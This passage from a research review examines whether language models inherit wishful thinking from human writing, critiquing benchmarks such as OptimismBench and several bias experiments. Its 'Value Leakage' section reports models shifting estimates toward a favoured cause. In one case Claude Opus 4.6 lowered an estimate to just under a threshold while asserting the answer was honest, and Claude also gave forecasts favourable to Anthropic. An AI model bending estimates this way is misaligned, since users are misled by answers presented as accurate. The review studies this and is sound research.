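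With this encouragement, three models showed wishful thinking even about the urn. Claude Opus 3 put the chance of a blue ball at 65.7% when blue was highly desirable and 35.5% when it was highly undesirable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61.5% and 38.5%. Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning showed a smaller gap, giving 52.5% and 45.0%. Yongsatianchot and Marsella concluded that models show the bias in a task like this one only when the prompt explicitly mentions hope.

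The word "hopeful" affected the models' estimates even when the character had nothing to gain. In a tutorial round with no money involved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Opus 3 still put the chance of blue above 50% and mentioned feeling optimistic in their answers. Some of the shift therefore came from the word and not from the stakes.

These models can imitate wishful thinking when asked to, but mostly do not show it otherwise. Yongsatianchot and Marsella suspect that training as an assistant suppresses it, because earlier work found that models keep their own abilities when they play characters who should lack them. The two researchers tested only chat models, so a base model continuing a fan's monologue might show more wishful thinking.

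### The answer was already in the prompt

Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast the urn result with experiments in which people are hopeful about games of chance. However, Irwin's card players made outright predictions, and people who judge likelihoods in such games show no bias on average. By that standard, the models' answers about the urn were much like people's. Asking the model to name the colour of the ball would match the card task more closely.

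A bigger problem for the question of inheritance is that every prompt supplied a probability, which the model could repeat without drawing on anything fans had written. Unlike the Orlando Sharks, the Miami Dolphins are a real National Football League team that fans have written about for decades. A model that had absorbed those fans' optimism could still have answered 50% because the prompt gave that figure. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that models had no tilt when a scenario stated the chance.

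Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether it matters who faces the outcome. In scenarios that gave no probability, they changed "a person" to "you" or "your friend" and asked again. The tilt moved by less than 2 points in the two models they checked. Addressing a model as the person concerned does not seem to give it much of a stake.

### Political opinions instead of forecasts

Wishful thinking is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four American studies of motivated reasoning on ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. The original studies had 8,558 participants and gave some of them a reason to side with their party and others a reason to be accurate. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party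 affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The other studies covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and taxes and education.

The models received the same information and questions as the human participants, and rated their support on the same scales at least 44 times per condition. Pate and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same among models, using a correlation that would be 1 if people and models ranked the conditions identically and 0 if the rankings were unrelated. Of the 22 comparisons with enough answers, three were statistically significant, and the highest correlation was 0.53. The models' answers did not get closer to people's when the team asked for reasons or, in the one study where they tried it, gave the models participants' traits, such as age, party and income.

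This is weak evidence about forecasts. The questions were about which policy to support, not what would happen, and having to justify a party affiliation may have little effect on a chatbot that has none. In the fracking and nanotube study, the models supported the technology in nearly every condition, so any effect of a motive would have been hard to detect. Pate and colleagues use "base LLM" to mean a finished chat model without a persona, so their study cannot show what pretraining alone produces.

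Many models also refused to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies. Claude 3 Haiku withheld answers about the energy law only when the prompt told it to expect to justify a party affiliation. So a motive can change whether a model answers, and this would not show up in the average of the remaining answers.

### Newer models and a donation to a good cause

All ten models in the role-play study date from early 2025 or before. So do most of the models Pate and colleagues tested, though their newest, Mistral Small 4, is from 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the role-play experiment on the leading models of 2026.

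The nearest test of recent models comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. Their prompts supplied no probability and assigned no character. In a task called Donation Bet, they asked for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes:

1. The model answers the plain question many times, and its median answer becomes the threshold.
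2. A new prompt adds that the user has a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one.
3. Another prompt swaps the two causes.

If the bet had no effect on a model's estimates, they would fall on the favorable side of the threshold about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one example, a summary of Opus 4.6's reasoning showed its estimate falling from 54 million spots to 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million. The same summary included a firm claim that the answer was honest.

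These estimates follow a desired outcome, but they don't meet Krizan and Windschitl's definition of wishful thinking, because the model's answer determines where the money goes. A model might move its estimate to help the good cause, and Qwen3.6 explicitly reasoned that way.

Another of the team's tasks avoids this problem. A user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely it is that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no bias in favor of OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

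A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected to *Value Leakage* that Gemini showed most of the same shift for Anthropic, although Gemini has no stake in that company. The authors replied that the user's investment is irrelevant to the question as literally asked. That makes the shift an error but does not show that loyalty caused it. If Gemini shares most of the shift, the cause may be something both models learned about Anthropic from their training text, whether other people's optimism or just information.

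Betley and colleagues have stronger evidence from a question about a tweet. The tweet argued that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, and tagged one company. The user asked for the chance that *any* company would succeed with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave higher chances when the tweet tagged Anthropic. This bias differs between developers' models, but the developers probably train on much of the same text, so partisan writing on the public web probably doesn't explain all of it.

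It is also unclear whether models have stakes of their own. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models changed the quality of their work in response to role-play instructions, but not when better work would lead to outcomes they said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Learning from good and bad news

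Hope could also affect how a forecaster responds to results. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each play paid 50 cents or nothing, and the model saw the result only for the machine it had chosen. The researchers estimated that the model's expectations moved 87% of the way toward a result that was better than expected, but only 10% of the way toward one that was worse.

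Suppose the model expects 25 cents from a machine. A win would raise that to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5. This looks like wishful thinking, but the researchers inferred the expectations from the model's choices, so a model that tended to repeat its last choice would also seem to ignore losses.

Medical estimates show the opposite pattern. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (2026), strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved models' risk estimates 19.7 points more than matching evidence of improvement. For subtle evidence, the difference was 4.8 points. If the models had absorbed a general hope that patients recover, good news should have moved their estimates more. Medical writing or post-training may instead have taught them caution.

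### Playing a fan and becoming one

Sonnet and DeepSeek gave neutral forecasts when they had no role to play, as would be expected if they only imitated a fan when assigned that role. In principle, training on enough first-person text could turn the imitation into a bias.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a process of this kind in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, though with beliefs about the self instead of hopes. They trained ten chat models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, all written from a single belief, such as "I am incapable". For each new situation, the models then chose among six replies that each expressed a different belief. The share of replies matching the trained belief rose from 17% to between 31% and 41%, even on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

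During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that description or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44 to 88% of the shift in belief remained. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions also answered "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though both could answer those questions correctly. Putting a belief in the prompt affected choices and behaviour in much the same way as training did, so a single answer may not show whether a model is playing a role.

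Pretraining text mostly records what other people think. Wu and colleagues tested this case too, by presenting the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and three models kept roughly three-quarters or more of the shift. A model might therefore pick up a fan's outlook from text that only describes it.

Ordinary training text is much less uniform, though. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with ones written from another belief, the target belief was less distinct than when they used neutral replacements. Football writing is mixed in the same way, since fans of A and fans of B contradict each other.

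## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

When a model gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam, that answer alone can't show whether the model is too hopeful or the student is well prepared. Cho and Koshiyama therefore also asked for the chance that the student would not pass. Their benchmark, OptimismBench, gives the model no character to play and no stake in the result, which makes it closer to ordinary use than the role-play experiments. They classed 14 of 16 models as optimistic, but their score measures something other than optimism. If it did measure optimism, the result would mean that most models lean toward good outcomes in general, and hopeful human writing would be an obvious possible cause.

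### Sixty scenarios with two questions each

The main part of the benchmark has 60 short scenarios, ten each on studying, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. In another, a clothing shop is considering selling online. The scenarios give no probabilities, and Cho and Koshiyama wrote them so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%. They asked each model for the chance of the good outcome ("passes the exam") and, in a separate prompt, for the chance of the bad one ("does not pass the exam"). Each answer was a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning. Most models answered every question ten times, and some answered five times.

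The student must either pass or not pass, so the two chances should add up to 100. The researchers measured departures from this with a score they call Skew:

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)).

They averaged it over the scenarios and read a positive result as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

The 14 positive averages ranged from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. All 16 averages differed reliably from zero. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals to commit, but including them changed no score by more than 1.3 points. The smallest model had the highest score at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the larger model did at Mistral.

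Skew was zero on 15 control items that stated a chance or let the model calculate one, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. The models can therefore make complementary chances add up to 100%, and they fail to do so only when they have to estimate a probability themselves.

The estimates also responded to evidence. In the two models tested, one encouraging sentence, such as that the student had got several practice questions right, raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. But in a separate test, where the researchers strengthened the evidence step by step, five models' estimates moved the wrong way in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

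### Swapping good and bad changes nothing

Without the brackets, the formula is

Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100.

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change their sum, so every model would have received the same score if the researchers had called failing the exam the good outcome and passing it the bad one. A measure of optimism should change sign when the good and bad outcomes are swapped.

A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 30% scores 0, and so does a model with those figures reversed. A model that gives 60% to both scores +20, although it rates them equally likely. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. These ratings make success more than four times as likely as failure, yet the model scores −15, which counts as pessimism.

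In the researchers' appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The researchers calculate 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 and call the response pessimistic. The example shows that they recorded the second answer as the chance of the bad outcome. Their formula would make more sense if they had recorded it in reverse, as the chance of avoiding that outcome.

A little algebra shows what the two answers can reveal. Let *p* be the true chance of the good outcome. Suppose that a model adds *h* points to the good outcome out of hope, taking them from the bad one, and adds *a* points to whichever outcome the question names. Then

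P(good) = *p* + *h* + *a*

P(bad) = 100 − *p* − *h* + *a*.

Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 gives 2*a*, so Skew does not depend on hope (*h*). Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 2(*p* + *h*) − 100, which depends on hope but not on *a*.

In the match between clubs A and B, the true chance is 50%, and A's more numerous fans have tilted the model four points toward A. If the model also adds six points to the chance of whichever outcome it is asked about, it will give A a 60% chance of winning and B a 52% chance. These add up to 112%, which is 12 points too high, so *a* = 6. Half the difference between them is 4, the tilt toward A. Without the six points, the model would give 54% and 46%, and Skew would be zero despite the inherited wishful thinking.

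The fans themselves might score zero too. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people's probabilities for two complementary outcomes add up to about 100%. A fan who gives A a 60% chance will usually give B about 40%.

### Why the two answers don't add up

Earlier studies had used the same sum without treating it as a measure of optimism. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models for the probabilities of claims and their negations. They counted how often the sum was off by more than a given amount in either direction. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o's sum was off by more than 10 points on 59% of the pairs.

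Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, kept the sign of the difference from 100, but interpreted a positive difference as too much probability given to "yes". Most of their questions were about how two sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, so there was no outcome to hope for. They still found sums far from 100. When they took the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would begin its answer with "yes", the sum was 26 points too low on average. When they asked the same model to write down a probability, the sum was 5 points too high. Under OptimismBench's interpretation, the model would be pessimistic by the first measure and optimistic by the second, on the same questions.

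The percentages given for two opposites can also fail to add up to 100 when there is no event to predict. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage various words stand for. The figures for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 on average, compared with 85 for people. Petridis and colleagues point out that a sum other than 100 doesn't show which word's figure is off, or in which direction.

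One possible cause is a default number. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), the researchers suggest that models, like people, mix their evidence about an event with a prior expectation that pulls every estimate toward the same value. They illustrate this with a pull toward 50%, which cannot produce Skew, because it raises one of the two answers by as much as it lowers the other. A pull toward a different number can. If the default is *m* and has weight *w* in the answer, then

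Skew = 2*w*(*m* − 50).

A default of 60 with a weight of one half would give +10, which is GPT-5.4's score. On items that state the chance, the default should have no weight and Skew should be zero, as it was. Some models may overuse certain numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias* (2026) proposes that post-training causes this kind of overuse in models that grade other texts.

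Skew therefore looks like a form of acquiescence, or of its opposite when it is negative, but only in a narrow sense, because a model that gives high numbers does not necessarily tend to say yes. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored +13.1 in OptimismBench, but in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* it chose the second of two options 31% more often when the question was reworded so that this option became "no".

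Asking the two questions separately may also matter. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for the chance that Donald Trump would win a state in the 2020 election and for the chance that Joe Biden would. The model could see its seven most recent answers, and its two figures differed from a total of 100 by an average of only 0.004 points, compared with 25 points for people who answered the same questions. GPT-5's near-perfect sums show only that its answers were consistent with each other. The sums would have been just as close to 100 if it had given Trump ten points too many in every state and Biden ten too few.

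Newer models may score close to zero for the same reason. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they almost always passed simple consistency checks. OptimismBench would detect no optimism in coherent answers, however hopeful the forecasts were.

### The researchers' best reply

Cho and Koshiyama describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency and advise readers to compare models with each other instead of treating a score as an error in points. They also split Skew into two parts, one for good outcomes and one for bad, each showing how far the average answer lies from 50. They class a model as classically optimistic if its average is above 50 for good outcomes and below 50 for bad ones, and as pessimistic if the reverse is true. They published the split for six models, based on five runs each. The last column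 below is calculated from their figures by removing the shared excess *a*.

| Model | Average for good outcomes | Average for bad outcomes | Skew | Good outcomes without the shared excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
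| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

None of the six models fits the researchers' pattern for optimism. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they class as optimistic, fit their pattern for pessimism, although Haiku's average for good outcomes is almost exactly 50. After the shared excess is removed, Sonnet's answers are no more pessimistic than Haiku's and slightly more optimistic than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

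Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of this. They write that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both chances rather than from optimism. They defend the label for Sonnet by saying that it underrates good outcomes but estimates bad ones almost accurately. But "accurate" here means close to 50, and nobody knows how often the students in these scenarios would really fail. If most new exercise routines fail within months, even 47% could be too hopeful. Every model got the same scenarios, though, so the last column can still be used to compare the models. Its values run from 46 to 51, a much narrower range than in Skew.

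In the paper's examples, the bad outcome contains "not", so a model that handles "not" badly could appear to treat bad news differently. Adding pairs in which the good outcome contains "not", such as a patient who does not relapse, would help separate the effect of negation from the effect of bad news.

A comparison with outside judgements also gives little support to the labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether machine-learning research proposals were methodologically sound, and compared their answers with expert reviewers' ratings. On average, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 72%, Sonnet 4.6 63% and GPT-5.4 35%. In OptimismBench, the two Claude models were the pessimists and GPT-5.4 was an optimist, so someone who used Skew to choose a cautious reviewer would have picked a more lenient one. However, approving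 a proposal is not the same as forecasting, and some of the leniency may be a habit of agreeing.

### Warning a model about its optimism

Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often show optimism bias, "overestimating the probability of positive outcomes and underestimating negative ones", and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. The researchers concluded that the warning had removed about a third of the bias and that the rest must have a deeper cause than the prompt.

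That conclusion does not follow. A model that obeyed the warning would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise them for bad ones. If it moved from 55% for each to 50% for good outcomes and 60% for bad ones, its average estimate would still be 55% and its Skew would still be +10, so the warning would appear to have had no effect. A fall in the average could mean that GPT-5.4 became less hopeful, or just that it gave lower numbers to everything. Separate averages for the two kinds of question would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports only the overall figure. A warning about pessimism would also have been a useful control.

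Ho and colleagues' results suggest that a general shift is a real possibility. When they told models to rate a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong, the models became harsher but no better at telling weak proposals from sound ones. Approvals of weak proposals fell from 74% to 20%, but approvals of sound ones also fell, from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The test that replaced "a person" with "you" or "your friend" may have the same weakness. If Cho and Koshiyama measured its small effect in Skew, a model could have become more hopeful for the user, moving from a 60% chance of success and 40% chance of failure to 70% and 30%, without any change in its score.

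### Recommendations and risks

The sign of the score depends on what the researchers ask for. In a smaller test of seven models on ten scenarios, they also asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and its alternative, and how significant the opportunities and risks were. They applied the same formula to the answers to both questions.

For recommendations, six of the seven models had negative scores, the lowest being −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. For opportunities and risks, all seven had positive scores, between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they make recommendations but favor opportunities when they assess a situation.

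But neither pair of ratings needs to add up to 100. In one scenario, the choice is whether a council should approve a plan for bike lanes as it stands or postpone it for further study. A model can reasonably rate both options low if it would rate approving a revised plan higher. Llama's two ratings added up to only about 30 on average, which means it rated both options low, not that it favored the safer one. Similarly, a new business can have both great opportunities and great risks. Rating both at 80 would give a score of +60 without any contradiction or preference for good news.

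### Eleven models before and after post-training

The part of the study that bears most directly on inheritance compares base models, which should already show any optimism that came from the training text, with their chat versions. Cho and Koshiyama ran the 60 scenarios on 11 such pairs:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
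| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that each family's post-training sets the direction of the bias. They hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which other studies link to overconfidence, while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness.

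If a rise and a fall were equally likely, five falls out of five would happen by chance one time in 32, and four rises out of four one time in 16. These odds overstate the evidence, because models in a family share much of their training and aren't independent trials. A model's family also doesn't reliably determine the sign of its final score. The four small Qwen3 chat models in the table range from −21.4 to +2.1, but two larger Qwen3 models in the main test scored +9.6 and +11.2.

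Many of the base models' answers were also unusable because they did not follow the requested format. The researchers could read only 58 to 63% of the answers from the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, and 11% of those from the Mistral base model. They report that Llama's failures did not depend on whether a question was about a good or a bad outcome. The failures therefore wouldn't bias a comparison between good and bad outcomes, but they could still bias Skew, which depends on how high the numbers are overall, because the numbers in the readable answers may be unusually high or low.

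The table shows how much probability each model gives to whichever outcome the question names. The smallest Llama base model gave the two outcomes chances that added up to about 66, and the Gemma chat model gave them 136. These totals look more like habits in how the models use numbers than views about students and shopkeepers. Post-training changed the habits a great deal but did not consistently improve them, since six of the 11 chat models ended up further from zero than their base models. The table can't show whether post-training also made the models more hopeful.

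### Six languages and the positivity of human text

Human writing has a positive slant. Dodds and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, had people rate about 100,000 words from 24 collections of text in ten languages. The words leaned positive in every collection, largely regardless of how often writers used them. An earlier study, *Positivity of the English language* (2011), found that positive words strongly outnumber negative ones in English.

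Cho and Koshiyama tested for this by translating their scenarios and instructions. They reasoned that if some languages are more positive than others, a model that inherited the difference should score higher in those languages. They compared 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The average score varied little by language, from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian. The standard deviation between models was 7.2 points, 4.7 times the typical standard deviation between languages for a single model. They concluded that models do not inherit the differences in positivity found in human text.

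This would be weak evidence even with a better score. A model asked a question in Korean can still use what it learned from text in other languages, so wishful thinking learned from English text could affect its answers in every language. Positive wording is also a poor measure of how optimistic a forecast is. A eulogy may be full of warm words without forecasting anything, and "the shop will close by spring" is a pessimistic forecast in neutral words.

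The bigger problem is again the formula, which can miss a difference in hope between languages. Suppose Spanish text made a model more hopeful, so that it put the student's chance of passing at 65% when asked in Spanish and 60% when asked in English. If it put the chance of not passing at 35% and 40%, it would score zero in both languages. The comparison shows that a model's habits with numbers carry over from one language to another, but not whether hope does.

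### What the answers can still show

Any test of inheritance has to account for the habit that Skew measures. GPT-5.4's score of +10 means that it adds about five points to whichever outcome the question names. A researcher who asked it only for the chance that a popular club would win might mistake those five points for the influence of the club's fans. Asking about both clubs and taking half the difference would remove them, if the habit raises both answers equally.

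Cho and Koshiyama released all the responses along with the benchmark, and these may also be enough to answer the question they set out to study. A base model and its chat version were given the same scenarios, so the unknown true chance cancels out if we take the gap between each model's answers about the good and bad outcomes and compare the two gaps. If a base model gives 56% and 44% and its chat version gives 62% and 38%, post-training has made its forecasts six points more hopeful, although Skew is zero for both. The same calculation would work between languages. It would show whether the lean toward good outcomes was there before post-training or appeared with it. It would not show whose hopes the model had learned, or whether either version was too optimistic, which would require scenarios with known results.

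## The first number that comes to mind

In OptimismBench, models gave considered probabilities, but many everyday uses call for quicker numbers. A user might want an imaginary patient for a training exercise, or fifty made-up customers for testing a website, and the model has to invent their ages, incomes and dates. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) argued that such numbers shift away from the model's stated average and toward its stated ideal. The conference version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), added a much larger study. If they are right, and if the ideals come from training text, a model's invented numbers could lean toward what writers thought good even when its forecasts do not.

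### Flubbing

The idea comes from psychology. Bear and Knobe argued in 2017 that people's sense of what is normal mixes how things are with how they ought to be. In 2020 Bear and colleagues tested this with an invented activity called flubbing. Their 1,200 participants saw 100 amounts of flubbing, each with a health grade, and then reported the first number of minutes that came to mind. That number was higher than the participants' own estimates of the average when long sessions earned the best grades, and lower when short sessions did. The two did not reliably differ when the best grade went to 50 minutes, close to the middle.

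The formula that best fitted the answers multiplies how common each amount is by *e* raised to the power of its value. Mayraz's formula for wishful belief has the same form, but it describes what people believe rather than which example comes to mind.

Bear and colleagues also asked about ordinary life. People put the average time spent watching television at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63, and the first number that came to mind was 2.87. Sivaprasad and colleagues measure the shift as

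shift = (average − first number) × sign(average − ideal).

The last term is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so the shift is positive whenever the first number is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing the shift by the distance between the average and the ideal puts every question on one scale, with 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal. For television, that gives 0.51 / 1.75 = 0.29. The shift is positive for 28 of the 39 everyday questions in the human data.

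### Glubbing

For language models, Sivaprasad and colleagues changed a letter and made flubbing into a hobby called glubbing:

1. The prompt introduces glubbing and explains that doctors advise patients to do as much of it as possible.
2. It lists the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve centred on 45. Each figure has a grade, from A+ for the longest hours to D− for the shortest.
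3. The model gives the first number of glubbing hours that comes to mind. In a separate prompt, it gives the average.
4. A second version warns that long hours are dangerous and reverses the grades. A neutral version gives the best grades to middling hours.

This is the cleanest test in the study. Nobody had written about glubbing, so the models had no statistics or health advice to recall. The researchers knew the true distribution and decided which end of it was good, much as psychologists toss a coin to decide which team a student will want to win.

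The models' averages were accurate in every version, between 44.5 and 45.2 hours. Their first numbers, averaged over 100 runs, were not:

| Model | Short hours good | Middling hours good | Long hours good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

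The first four models' answers fell by 7 to 10 hours when short hours were good, but rose by less than 2 when long hours were good. Mistral's and Mixtral's answers shifted more when long hours were good. When short hours were good, they rose slightly, which is the wrong direction, and the paper counts Mixtral's rise as significant. Still, every model's answer was 7 to 11 hours higher when long hours were good than when short hours were.

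Changing the request did not remove the effect. When the prompt told GPT-4 to make sure its number followed the distribution, it averaged 42.9 if short hours were good and 47.8 if long hours were good. When the prompt told it not to pick values higher than were likely, it still averaged 47.0 if long hours were good.

A more innocent explanation is that a model that has just read that doctors want everybody to glub as much as possible may take a request for "a number of glubbing hours" as a request for a sensible number. And because the value came from the prompt, the experiment shows only that models can mix value with frequency. Testing whether they do so with values absorbed from their training text requires questions about real life.

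### Three hours of sleep and four calories

In the first version of the study, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 about 40 everyday quantities, mostly the ones from the human experiment, and got usable answers for 36. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The numbers themselves are odd, however:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
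|---|---|---|---|
| Calories eaten in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| A country's international conflicts in a decade | 1.07 | 0 | 3.55 |

Of the 36 first numbers, 28 were between 2 and 5. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, all 40 answers were between 2 and 4, including three hours of sleep and four calories. They had asked for the first number that came to mind and told the model that there was no correct answer. GPT-4 seems to have responded to these instructions with arbitrary small numbers.

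A small number usually counts as a shift toward the ideal, because GPT-4's ideal was 0 for 19 of the 36 quantities and below its average for 30. A program that answered "3" to every question would have been on the ideal side of the average 26 times, two more than GPT-4 was. Cases where the ideal is higher than the average, such as sleep or exercise, are the informative ones. GPT-4 moved toward the ideal in two of those six cases, while people did so in six of seven.

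The published version removes part of this problem. It covers 500 quantities in ten areas, from schools to tourism, and uses questions such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" The model is no longer asked for an arbitrary number. The new wording also sounds less like a request for advice than the earlier phrase, hours "for a person to watch". Sivaprasad and colleagues excluded failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were the same, and found that 304 of GPT-4's 444 remaining answers (68%) fell on the ideal side. Across 14 models the share ranged from 54% to 78%, and it was higher in the chat model than in the base model in all five Llama pairs.

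Chance can't explain 304 out of 444, but a tendency toward low numbers could explain part of it, because the result is again a count of answers on one side of the average. Splitting the 500 quantities by whether the ideal lies above or below the average would show how much of the result that tendency explains.

Most drivers get no parking tickets in a year and a few get many, so the average is higher than what a typical driver gets. A model that describes a typical driver will therefore answer below the average and closer to the ideal of zero, even if ideals have no influence on its answer. The same is probably true of lies, drinks and hours on social media. Glubbing avoids this problem because its values follow a bell curve, where the typical value and the average are the same.

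The published version's comparison with people also still includes the near-3 answers. The correlation between human and model shifts in that comparison is −0.02, which Sivaprasad and colleagues take as a sign that the model's values differ from ours. But the correlation would also be close to zero if the model gave a default answer most of the time.

### Recovery times

An ideal comes closest to a hope in health, since patients and doctors both want a quick recovery. In the published version, GPT-4 plays a doctor, reads a list of four symptoms and estimates the recovery time in weeks. The researchers then ask for the average and ideal recovery times.

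GPT-4's estimate fell on the same side of the average as the ideal for 26 of the 35 lists, which would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.003). The ideal was shorter than the average for 30 of the 35, so a shift toward the ideal usually made the estimate more optimistic. For example, GPT-4 estimated 5.3 weeks for a fever with muscle stiffness, muscle spasms and difficulty swallowing, compared with an average of 6.5 and an ideal of 4.3.

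Sivaprasad and colleagues see a danger to patients if such a model decides when to discharge them, but the effect is small. About two-thirds of the shifts toward the ideal that the paper lists are half a week or less, and across all the listed cases GPT-4's estimates are on average only about two days shorter than the averages it gave. Some of this may be rounding. GPT-4's averages mostly end in .5, while its other answers are often whole numbers. For chest pain, for example, it gave an average of 12.5 weeks, an ideal of 12 and an estimate of 12. The estimate that differed most from the average moved away from the ideal. For thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision, GPT-4 estimated 12 weeks, although its average was 9.5 and its ideal 4.

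The study measures GPT-4's estimate against what GPT-4 itself calls average. Nobody compared either figure with data from real patients, so the shorter estimate might even be the more accurate one. The study shows that two answers from one model differ in a hopeful direction, but it doesn't establish a positive signed error.

### Chat models that cannot toss a coin

Chat models mostly do not draw their answers at random from a distribution of possible answers, although the word "sampling" in the title of Sivaprasad and colleagues' published paper suggests that they do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate attempts. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. Asked to pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at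 random, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in about half. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of attempts.

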